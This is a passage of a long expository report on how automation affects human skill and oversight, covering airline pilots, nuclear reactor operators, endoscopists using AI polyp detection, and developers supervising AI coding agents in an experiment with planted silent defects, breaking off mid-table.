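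In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events that the rules require them to practise. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the events were presented as they were in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that the pilots had practised the responses but not how to recognise when they were needed.

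An invented example shows how far a check can mislead. Suppose that pilots carry out the right response 95% of the time once they know which failure they have, but recognise the failure unprompted only 60% of the time. In an announced drill, 95% succeed. On a real flight, the share would be:

0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

More drills of the same kind could raise this to 60% at most, even if they made the response perfect. Training that improved recognition from 60% to 80% would raise it to 76%, but an airline that measured success only in announced drills would see no improvement.

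The 2014 study supports the same conclusion. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the practice may cover only a few familiar failures. Training with planted failures had a similar limit in the process-plant experiment.

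### Training for surprise

Unpredictable training seems to prepare pilots better for surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues taught 20 pilots to handle control problems in an aircraft model that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable way, while the other ten practised the same failures in varied situations without knowing what would come next. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but understood the problem better and flew better in a later surprise scenario.

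The experiment was small and tested people on knowledge they had just acquired. It does not show whether surprise training still helps six months later, which an airline would need to know to decide how often to repeat the training.

European Union rules adopted in December 2020 let airlines replace traditional checks with evidence-based training. Instructors assess general competencies, such as situation awareness and problem solving, and crews face a range of scenarios over three years instead of the same few manoeuvres every time. This should make rehearsed responses less useful, as long as crews don't tell each other what is in the current scenario.

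Unexpected failures test how pilots respond to an event, but some dangerous conditions involve no event. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) discusses Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which the Soviet Union shot down in 1983. The Boeing 747's autopilot had stayed in a mode that held a compass heading instead of changing to the mode that followed the programmed route, and the pilots probably did not realise this. No instrument had failed, and the aircraft flew steadily in the wrong direction.

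Barshi, a NASA researcher and a pilot, argues that people who supervise automation must learn the states it passes through and the conditions for each change, so that they can notice when an expected change does not happen. He wants designers to make both changes and missed changes much easier to see. He also recommends "proper paranoia", which means remembering that a very reliable machine may do something unexpected at any minute. However, reminders to verify did little for Skitka's students. Knowing when the autopilot should change mode is more likely to help than general suspicion, because it gives a pilot something definite to look for.

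Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots practice navigating and diagnosing faults more often, during flights, in recurrent training or on computer-based simulators. This would cost less than extra hours in a full simulator, since pilots don't need a moving cockpit to work out where they are. They also suggest teaching pilots to monitor more actively, but doubt whether people can keep their thoughts on a system that seldom fails.

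Practice may also fail to help a crew that has too little time. Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots had to diagnose a fault from conflicting instrument readings. They generally took longer and checked more information than when the readings agreed. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed the fault less accurately. Results from a scenario without time pressure could therefore overstate how well a crew would reason in an emergency.

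### The safety record

Flying became much safer while automation spread. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly 40-fold improvement. In early 2025, the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from one fatal accident in 2023. The 2024 rate was still only about one fatal accident in 5.8 million flights.

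Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, airlines installed equipment that warns of high ground and nearby aircraft, and training improved. But the safety record makes it hard to argue that automated aircraft are more dangerous overall because their pilots have lost some skill. Practicing manual flying with passengers on board also carries its own risk, which pilots can avoid by using a simulator.

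In Skitka's first experiment, students with the automated aid also did better overall than those without it, despite the errors it caused. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the other group.

The good safety record also limits what pilots can learn from experience. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year for 30 years, or 12,000 in total, has about a 0.2% chance of being in a fatal accident at the 2024 rate. Nearly all pilots will retire without facing the worst situations they train for, so an airline's only evidence of how they would handle those situations is their performance in a simulator.

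Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that researchers could not yet show this to be as safe as having two. One concern was that the pilots would no longer be able to check each other for errors. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, and on Flight 447 two pilots, then three, missed the same stall. But only a second pilot can take over if the first falls ill, and a second pilot can catch mistakes when the two work from different evidence.

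## Nuclear control rooms: simulator studies and requalification

A crew can shut down a nuclear reactor in seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This heat is 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power immediately after shutdown and still about 1% a few hours later. The fuel can melt unless the plant carries the heat away, so the crew may have to direct the cooling for days.

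At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Another misleading reading led them to reduce the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve on the same pipe, and about half the core melted.

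US reactor operators now train and take tests in full-scale simulators, which copy the control room and calculate how the plant would respond. Researchers have also used these simulators to test the widely cited finding that the more a machine has been doing for people, the worse they cope with a failure.

### The lumberjack effect

That finding comes from a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, by a team that included Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and Dietrich Manzey. The analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

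The degree of automation depends on which parts of a task the machine does, and how much of each. The team divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a reactor, a computer might draw attention to falling pressure, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at the same stage, works at a later stage or covers more stages. This ranks systems but doesn't measure how much they differ. The ranking also doesn't show whether a computer that makes the whole diagnosis is more automated than one that only suggests an action, and none of the 18 experiments compared two such systems.

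Few of the original reports included effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems separately by degree of automation and by people's results. Systems whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

Take an experiment with three systems, where people do significantly better with the most automated one than with either of the others, and equally well with those two. The three systems form three pairs. Two pairs have the same order in both rankings, and the third is a tie in the results. With the usual adjustment for ties, tau is:

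2 ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The team then averaged the values from all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

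More automation therefore went with better routine performance but worse performance once people had to take over. Wickens had called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The evidence for the fall is much weaker than for the routine benefit. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns pointed in the predicted direction. The team used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the direction the researchers expect. With the more common two-sided tests, neither the breakdown result nor the situation awareness result would have been statistically significant. The method also gives small and large experiments the same weight and records any difference that missed statistical significance as no difference.

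The team's most specific claim concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The team suggested that people who choose actions themselves continue to understand the situation better, and advised designers to leave operators some part in those choices wherever they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, both from Manzey's research group, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. The average in the other seven experiments that measured it was only about −0.17. The 18 experiments also included the 1999 one in which people understood more when the system chose between options for them.

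Students took part in 14 of the experiments and experts in only three, so the meta-analysis provided little evidence about people who had done the job for years.

### Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has run experiments on automation with reactor operators since the 1990s. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four of the project's simulator studies and did not find the expected trade-off in any of them.

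*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports one of the four experiments in full. The experiment appears to date from 2002. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator with a computerised procedure system, which presents the steps of a written procedure and can carry out some of them. Each crew worked once without automation and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation.

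Every scenario included a fault similar to the one at Three Mile Island. In the first half-hour, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves that control the relief valves. One of the small valves failed, and a relief valve stayed open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to close a block valve on the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and, later, an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while other problems accumulated.

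The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly crews responded, how well they handled the fault, or their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop when the system was more automated.

The other three studies are harder to interpret. In one from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators helped only when something failed. The researchers used scores, recordings and interviews to identify 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track. After process experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. An experiment at a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work faster, but found no effect on how participants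 handled failures. Its statistics imply only six participants, whom the researchers describe in one passage as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

The remaining study, from 1998, raises doubts about ranking systems by their level of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting and timing what the automatic devices did, they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Automation and task change together in a working plant, so researchers can't vary the automation alone as they can in a laboratory.

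### What counts as a failure, and other disputes

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), that the Halden experiment could not settle the question. Their main objection was that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system never broke down or gave bad advice. If an aid keeps working, one would expect a higher degree of automation to help a crew manage a fault, or at least not to hurt.

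Mica Endsley, who rejected the Halden conclusions on other grounds, thought the stuck valve was a fair test because many real automation failures are like it. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued from aviation accidents that researchers often define failure too narrowly. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* supports their argument, because its autopilot worked as programmed. The loss of the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 is much closer to the breakdowns in the meta-analysis. The two sides were partly studying different kinds of events, and a crew may cope well with one kind but not the other.

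The Halden researchers and Wickens and colleagues also disagreed about how to measure awareness. After each scenario, the Halden operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored these ratings by how closely they agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that operators can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The Halden researchers answered that the questionnaire was based on an eye-tracking measure that had agreed with an established test of awareness, and that the meta-analysis had itself counted errors as signs of lost awareness. Ratings collected at the end of a scenario cannot show what the crew understood when the valve first stuck, so they are weak evidence that automation improves awareness and do not settle whether awareness was lower at that moment.

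Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real effect. Imagine that more automation would slow down three-quarters of all crews, and that researchers simply count how many of their eight are slower. For a statistically significant result, all eight would have to be slower, and the chance of that is:

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

The Halden analysis used more information than a simple count, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect. The researchers later added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and estimated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They again found no difference in response time or performance. That makes a large effect on these crews unlikely, but the researchers could have missed a smaller one.

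Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, although the lumberjack effect is a claim about the difference between routine performance and performance when automation fails. They wanted to give more weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty, which the Halden researchers thought might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. Pilots sometimes remember checks they never made, so self-reports should be treated with caution. But these operators could have found automation harder to work with and compensated by concentrating more, which performance scores would not show.

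Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so only the first could have surprised them. The researchers report that some crews still failed to find the solution in later scenarios, which suggests the task stayed difficult. But an operator who has just seen one failure is looking for the next, while operators at a working plant may go years without seeing one. The pilots who handled familiar emergencies badly when caught by surprise show how much this can matter.

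If the effect is in fact smaller in control rooms, the reason could be the crews' years of experience, their work in teams of three or their realistic equipment. Most of the students in the meta-analysis had none of these, and no experiment has separated the three factors. Expertise alone does not seem to make laboratory findings irrelevant, since *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, confirmed some of them with experts in a complex simulation. After three baseline experiments on the problem, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to check whether the results held for formerly licensed operators, in both a full-scale analogue simulator and a smaller digital one.

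Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anybody can predict performance in a complex plant from laboratory data, and prefer to draw design principles from studies of real work. Other researchers are more confident in the trade-off, and in 2025 some designers of automation that adapts to its operator still described the trade-off as clear. For control rooms, the evidence supports a more modest claim, that a crew that suddenly loses an aid may struggle more if the aid had been choosing the crew's actions. Nobody has established how much more a practised crew would struggle.

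### How reactor operators keep their licences

Nuclear regulators already require operators to practise. In the United States, Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to complete a requalification programme, which their plant runs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. Each programme lasts at most 24 months, and the next one follows promptly. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination during each programme and an operating test every year.

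The written examination covers subjects such as reactor theory, plant systems and procedures. In the operating test, a crew usually handles a series of faults in the simulator, and each operator also carries out individual tasks. The crew knows that something will go wrong but, unlike airline pilots in a traditional proficiency check, does not know what. For example, a pump might fail to start automatically, so that an operator has to notice and start it by hand.

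This simulator test is only partly unaided, because the crew keeps its written procedures and most of the plant's automatic protection still works in the simulation. Examiners learn whether operators can run the plant when some of their usual aids fail. They learn less about how the crew would manage if its instruments or procedures were misleading.

The standard programme also requires operators to practise certain operations and accident responses. They must practise some, including those for start-ups and losses of coolant, every year and others every two years. A plant may use a different programme if it bases the training on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves.

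To keep a licence active, an operator at a power reactor must not only pass tests but also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time worker's hours over 13 weeks. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role, including a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers.

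On most shifts the reactor runs steadily, so operators learn about the plant's current condition, such as which pump is out for repair, but get little practice with accidents. They get that practice in the simulator, which doesn't teach them about current repairs. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had the equivalent of the shifts but not of the simulator training.

When operators do not meet the requirements, the NRC may make them complete additional training and show evidence of it before they return to licensed duties. Each plant's programme must also provide accelerated retraining for operators whose results show they need it. In practice, when an operator fails, the plant takes them off licensed duty, retrains them on their weak areas and tests them again. The plant also learns from the failure what its training has missed. Some people have proposed examinations for AI developers,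 which would need similar rules for what happens after a failed test.

The figures in these rules are long-standing but may change, because a presidential order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole.

Frequent practice may explain why the Halden crews coped with more automation, but the experiments provide no evidence for this, because the researchers did not vary how much the crews had practised. The crews may equally have coped because they worked together, or because the aid never failed. To measure the effect of requalification, researchers would have to compare similar operators with different amounts of it, which no regulator is likely to allow at a working plant.

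### Refresher training in a simulated plant

In *Counteracting skill decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) taught students the start-up procedure of a simulated plant and compared four kinds of refresher in two experiments with 68 participants each. In one experiment, participants either practised the procedure again or performed it as a test. In the other, they either rehearsed it mentally or took a knowledge test without operating the plant.

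Both practice and demonstration helped people retain the skill, though demonstration took more mental effort. Mental rehearsal and the knowledge test preserved what people knew about the procedure, but their skill in carrying it out declined moderately. A plant that relied on written examinations alone could therefore have operators who describe a procedure correctly but perform it badly. The US requirement for both a written examination and an operating test is consistent with this result, although it is much older.

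Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared practice, a skill test and mental rehearsal. They recruited 240 engineering students for three studies of 80 each. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had three or four minutes to operate its valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time, and they also had to check a tank level every 50 seconds.

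In one study, the procedure was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In another, the students had to choose the last four steps based on a temperature. In the third, they had to run a second, short sequence alongside the main one whenever a tank became too full or too empty.

Participants trained for two hours in the first week. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour. One practised the start-up, one performed it as a test, and one went through it mentally, for example by visualising or drawing the steps. A fourth group had no refresher. In the third week, all four groups had to start the plant without help.

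In all three versions of the task, the refreshers reduced the number of mistakes, and practice reduced it most. In education, people who learn texts or word lists usually remember more after a test than after studying the material again, because they have to work to retrieve it. Frank and Kluge did not find this advantage, perhaps because practising a start-up already involves carrying out the steps, which makes it more like a test than rereading a text is.

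One explanation for the decline between sessions is that the skill stays in long-term memory, but newer and more frequent activities make it harder to retrieve until a refresher makes it accessible again. If that is right, experienced operators who seem to have forgotten a procedure could recover it faster than a beginner could learn it, but they would still be slow when an emergency required it.

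The students were beginners with two hours of training, and the researchers tested them only two weeks after it, so the results don't show whether a plant should repeat a refresher every month or every two years. The students also knew the procedure was coming. Even in the version with a choice of steps, they had learned beforehand which reading decided it. Nobody had to work out that a sensor was wrong, or what to do when no procedure fitted.

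### What practice preserves and what it costs

Repeated practice without help can keep a known procedure ready for use, even one that involves choices. Laboratory studies in which operators briefly returned to manual control suggest that such practice can also improve monitoring for a while. To preserve the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults, operators have to practice diagnosing faults they haven't seen before. Instructors need time to invent and test these scenarios, and each one loses some of its value once crews have talked about it.

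The main cost of training is operators' time. Many US plants employ five or six crews so that one can be in training while the others run the reactor. With six crews, each spends up to about nine weeks a year in training (52 ÷ 6). The plant also pays for the simulator, the instructors and the operators who cover the shifts.

The interval between refreshers affects total training time more than the length of each session does. Refreshing one procedure takes only half an hour, but an operator responsible for 60 rarely used procedures would need 30 hours to refresh them all. That comes to 15 hours a year if done every two years, and 360 hours, or nine working weeks, if done every month. A monthly schedule would fill the whole training allowance of a six-crew plant, leaving no time to practise unfamiliar faults.

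Reactor operators memorize only some actions. Immediately after a shutdown, they must carry out the first checks from memory because there is no time to look them up. For most of what follows, they open the written procedure and read each step aloud.

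## Endoscopists who work with AI detection

Unlike reactor operators, who can follow a written procedure after a shutdown, a doctor searching a bowel for small growths has to notice them. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the camera out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the examination.

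Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and marks anything that looks like a growth, typically with a box on the screen. The doctor then decides whether the mark is right. The software can analyse only what the camera shows, so a growth behind a fold stays hidden until the doctor moves the camera.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a high rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and in older people.

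### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations done in the three months or so before the introduction with those done in the three months or so after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the software.

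The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In examinations done without AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. That is about 6 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examined (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 fewer).

After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That would lower the original 28.4% rate to about 21.5%, so these differences between patients do not explain the fall.

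The harm from the fall in detection is harder to judge. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after AI was introduced. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the missed growths were mostly less advanced.

### Whether the software caused the fall

All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, and the study included no centres without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

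Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of all the patients.

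The doctors may also have been more rushed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* mentions that one examiner's detection rate can vary by more than 10% with time pressure, fatigue and similar factors. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this explanation because they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera.

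Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the second-period examinations with the software on. This is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original rate to about 34%. The rates with and without the software would both be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the software was on or off. The study cannot separate these explanations.

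If the software was responsible, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill, and the doctors could probably still recognize adenomas as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, the software was unlikely to erode those skills so quickly, and pilots keep their instrument-scanning skills for longer than that. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance was part of the cause. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

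### Weighing the loss against the gains

In most randomised trials, doctors detect more with the software on. The review *Colorectal Cancer* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 participants, in which the adenoma detection rate rose by 20% in relative terms. Results from ordinary practice are less consistent. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports a German trial in which experienced doctors had similar detection rates with and without AI. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a large trial in routine practice that found a benefit.

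Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials overstate the gain from AI, because the software looks better by comparison if doctors search less carefully on the days without it. In the second period in Poland, detection was about 3 percentage points higher with the software than without it, but about 3 points lower than before the centres had it.

The balance depends partly on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose that detection rises from 28.4% to 34.1% when it is on, as the meta-analysis would suggest, and falls to 22.4% when it is off. A centre that uses it in a share *p* of examinations then detects more overall if:

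5.7 × *p* > 6.0 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 51%. A centre that almost always uses the software would have a higher overall detection rate than it started with, even though its doctors did worse without it. With the Polish figure of 25.3% for examinations with AI, however, no value of *p* would return detection to its original level.

A higher detection rate also does not guarantee fewer cancers, because many of the additional adenomas are tiny. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, growths whose removal usually does not prevent cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of US records that found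 fewer cancers between examinations in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, but that comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes over those years.

### Norwegian and Japanese follow-ups

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure doesn't require laboratory analysis of the polyp, but it relies on the doctor's estimate of its size.

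| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although that estimate used a different measure. It is still consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%.

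The software did not help the experienced doctors even while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to change how they searched. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided detection, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be temporary.

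A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had installed the software in half its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Unaided detection did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, half of them without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

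The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on its research team. The editorial also says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

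*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software, with a cancer rate more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software's marks on trivial growths may distract doctors from serious ones. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and matching cannot balance characteristics that nobody recorded, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers to begin with.

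There is little direct evidence on other clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on unaided performance after AI use, although the Norwegian and Japanese studies also measured it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it. The three colonoscopy studies do not establish this for endoscopists. Unaided detection may fall in some settings, perhaps only temporarily, but researchers do not yet know which.

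### Finding growths alone and noticing the software's mistakes

Budzyń and colleagues measured whether doctors found growths when the AI was off. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this is the ability needed for a handover. The study did not measure error detection, which here means noticing the AI's mistakes while it is on.

The software can mark a harmless fold or leave a growth unmarked. A doctor who searches carefully without AI may still relax when it is on and miss the unmarked growths.

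In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or misleading.

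Detection rates with the AI on are a poor measure of whether doctors catch its mistakes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients have one adenoma and the software marks 27 of these adenomas. A doctor who accepts all the correct marks and finds nothing else has a detection rate of 27%, while one who also finds two of the three unmarked adenomas has a rate of 29%. Researchers would need about 8,000 examinations by each doctor to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart by their rates.

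In a separate letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less across the bowel lining and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment makes that plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it did not count how many unmarked growths doctors would miss in practice.

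### Preserving unaided skill

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule practice with the software off, in routine work or in simulation, and audit performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, along with structured assessments of competence. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, calls for basic competence in standard endoscopy and continuous monitoring of performance. Its recommendations come from expert consensus. Neither Van de Sande and colleagues' letter nor Levartovsky and Kopylov's reports a trial of the proposed practice sessions.

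For trainees, the concern is that they might never acquire the skill. The evidence so far is limited but encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, and found better quality measures among those trained with it.

The Polish centres unintentionally ran something close to a test of scheduled work without AI. After they introduced the software, it was off for 47% of the examinations in the analysis, yet unaided detection fell. If the software caused the decline, ordinary work without it was not enough to prevent the decline. The Japanese centre had a similar mix of aided and unaided examinations and saw no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, which a trial of scheduled work without AI would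 have to do. Ordinary work also differs from practice with feedback, because doctors rarely find out which growths they missed.

Feedback on each doctor's unaided rate would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate, a centre would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided examinations from before the change and another 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first three-month period, so each set would take nearly five years to collect. Pooling results across doctors is much faster but does not show which doctors need help.

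Centres could give individual feedback sooner by testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already located the growths. They could also add false marks to some recordings and remove correct marks from others to test whether doctors notice the software's mistakes. Such a test would not involve moving the camera to expose the lining, and doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they do during routine examinations.

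## Software developers who supervise AI coding agents

Researchers have tested people who supervise AI coding agents by planting mistakes, a method that could also show whether endoscopists notice their software's errors. A coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out a software task from an instruction in ordinary language. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next action. It makes changes itself, whereas earlier AI tools suggested code and developers decided where to put it.

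Coding agents can do a lot of work between one instruction and the next. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells. A typical session had about four user prompts, each of which led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

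By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can switch to automatic approval and look only at the finished work. The two kinds of supervision require different knowledge. When an agent asks to delete a folder, the user needs to know whether it contains anything important. But a harmless-looking edit to the billing file may introduce an error in how refunds are calculated, which the user can find only by reading or testing the new code.

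Stopping a coding agent is usually safe. Developers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo most edits, but they cannot always restore a deleted database or reverse a payment. Recognizing a reason to stop the agent is harder, because faulty code often looks as finished as correct code.

### Defects that pass the checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it was clearly doing a good job. Another said they didn't look at much of what an agent was doing unless something wasn't working. The researchers then designed an experiment to find out what people do when nothing appears to be wrong.

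The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a customer's charges and refunds. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it. They could not see what the checks contained, but the researchers told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

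The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two more it had a silent defect and still passed the checks. In the other two the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed it out.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Silent defect in the agent's code | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
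| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes held back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
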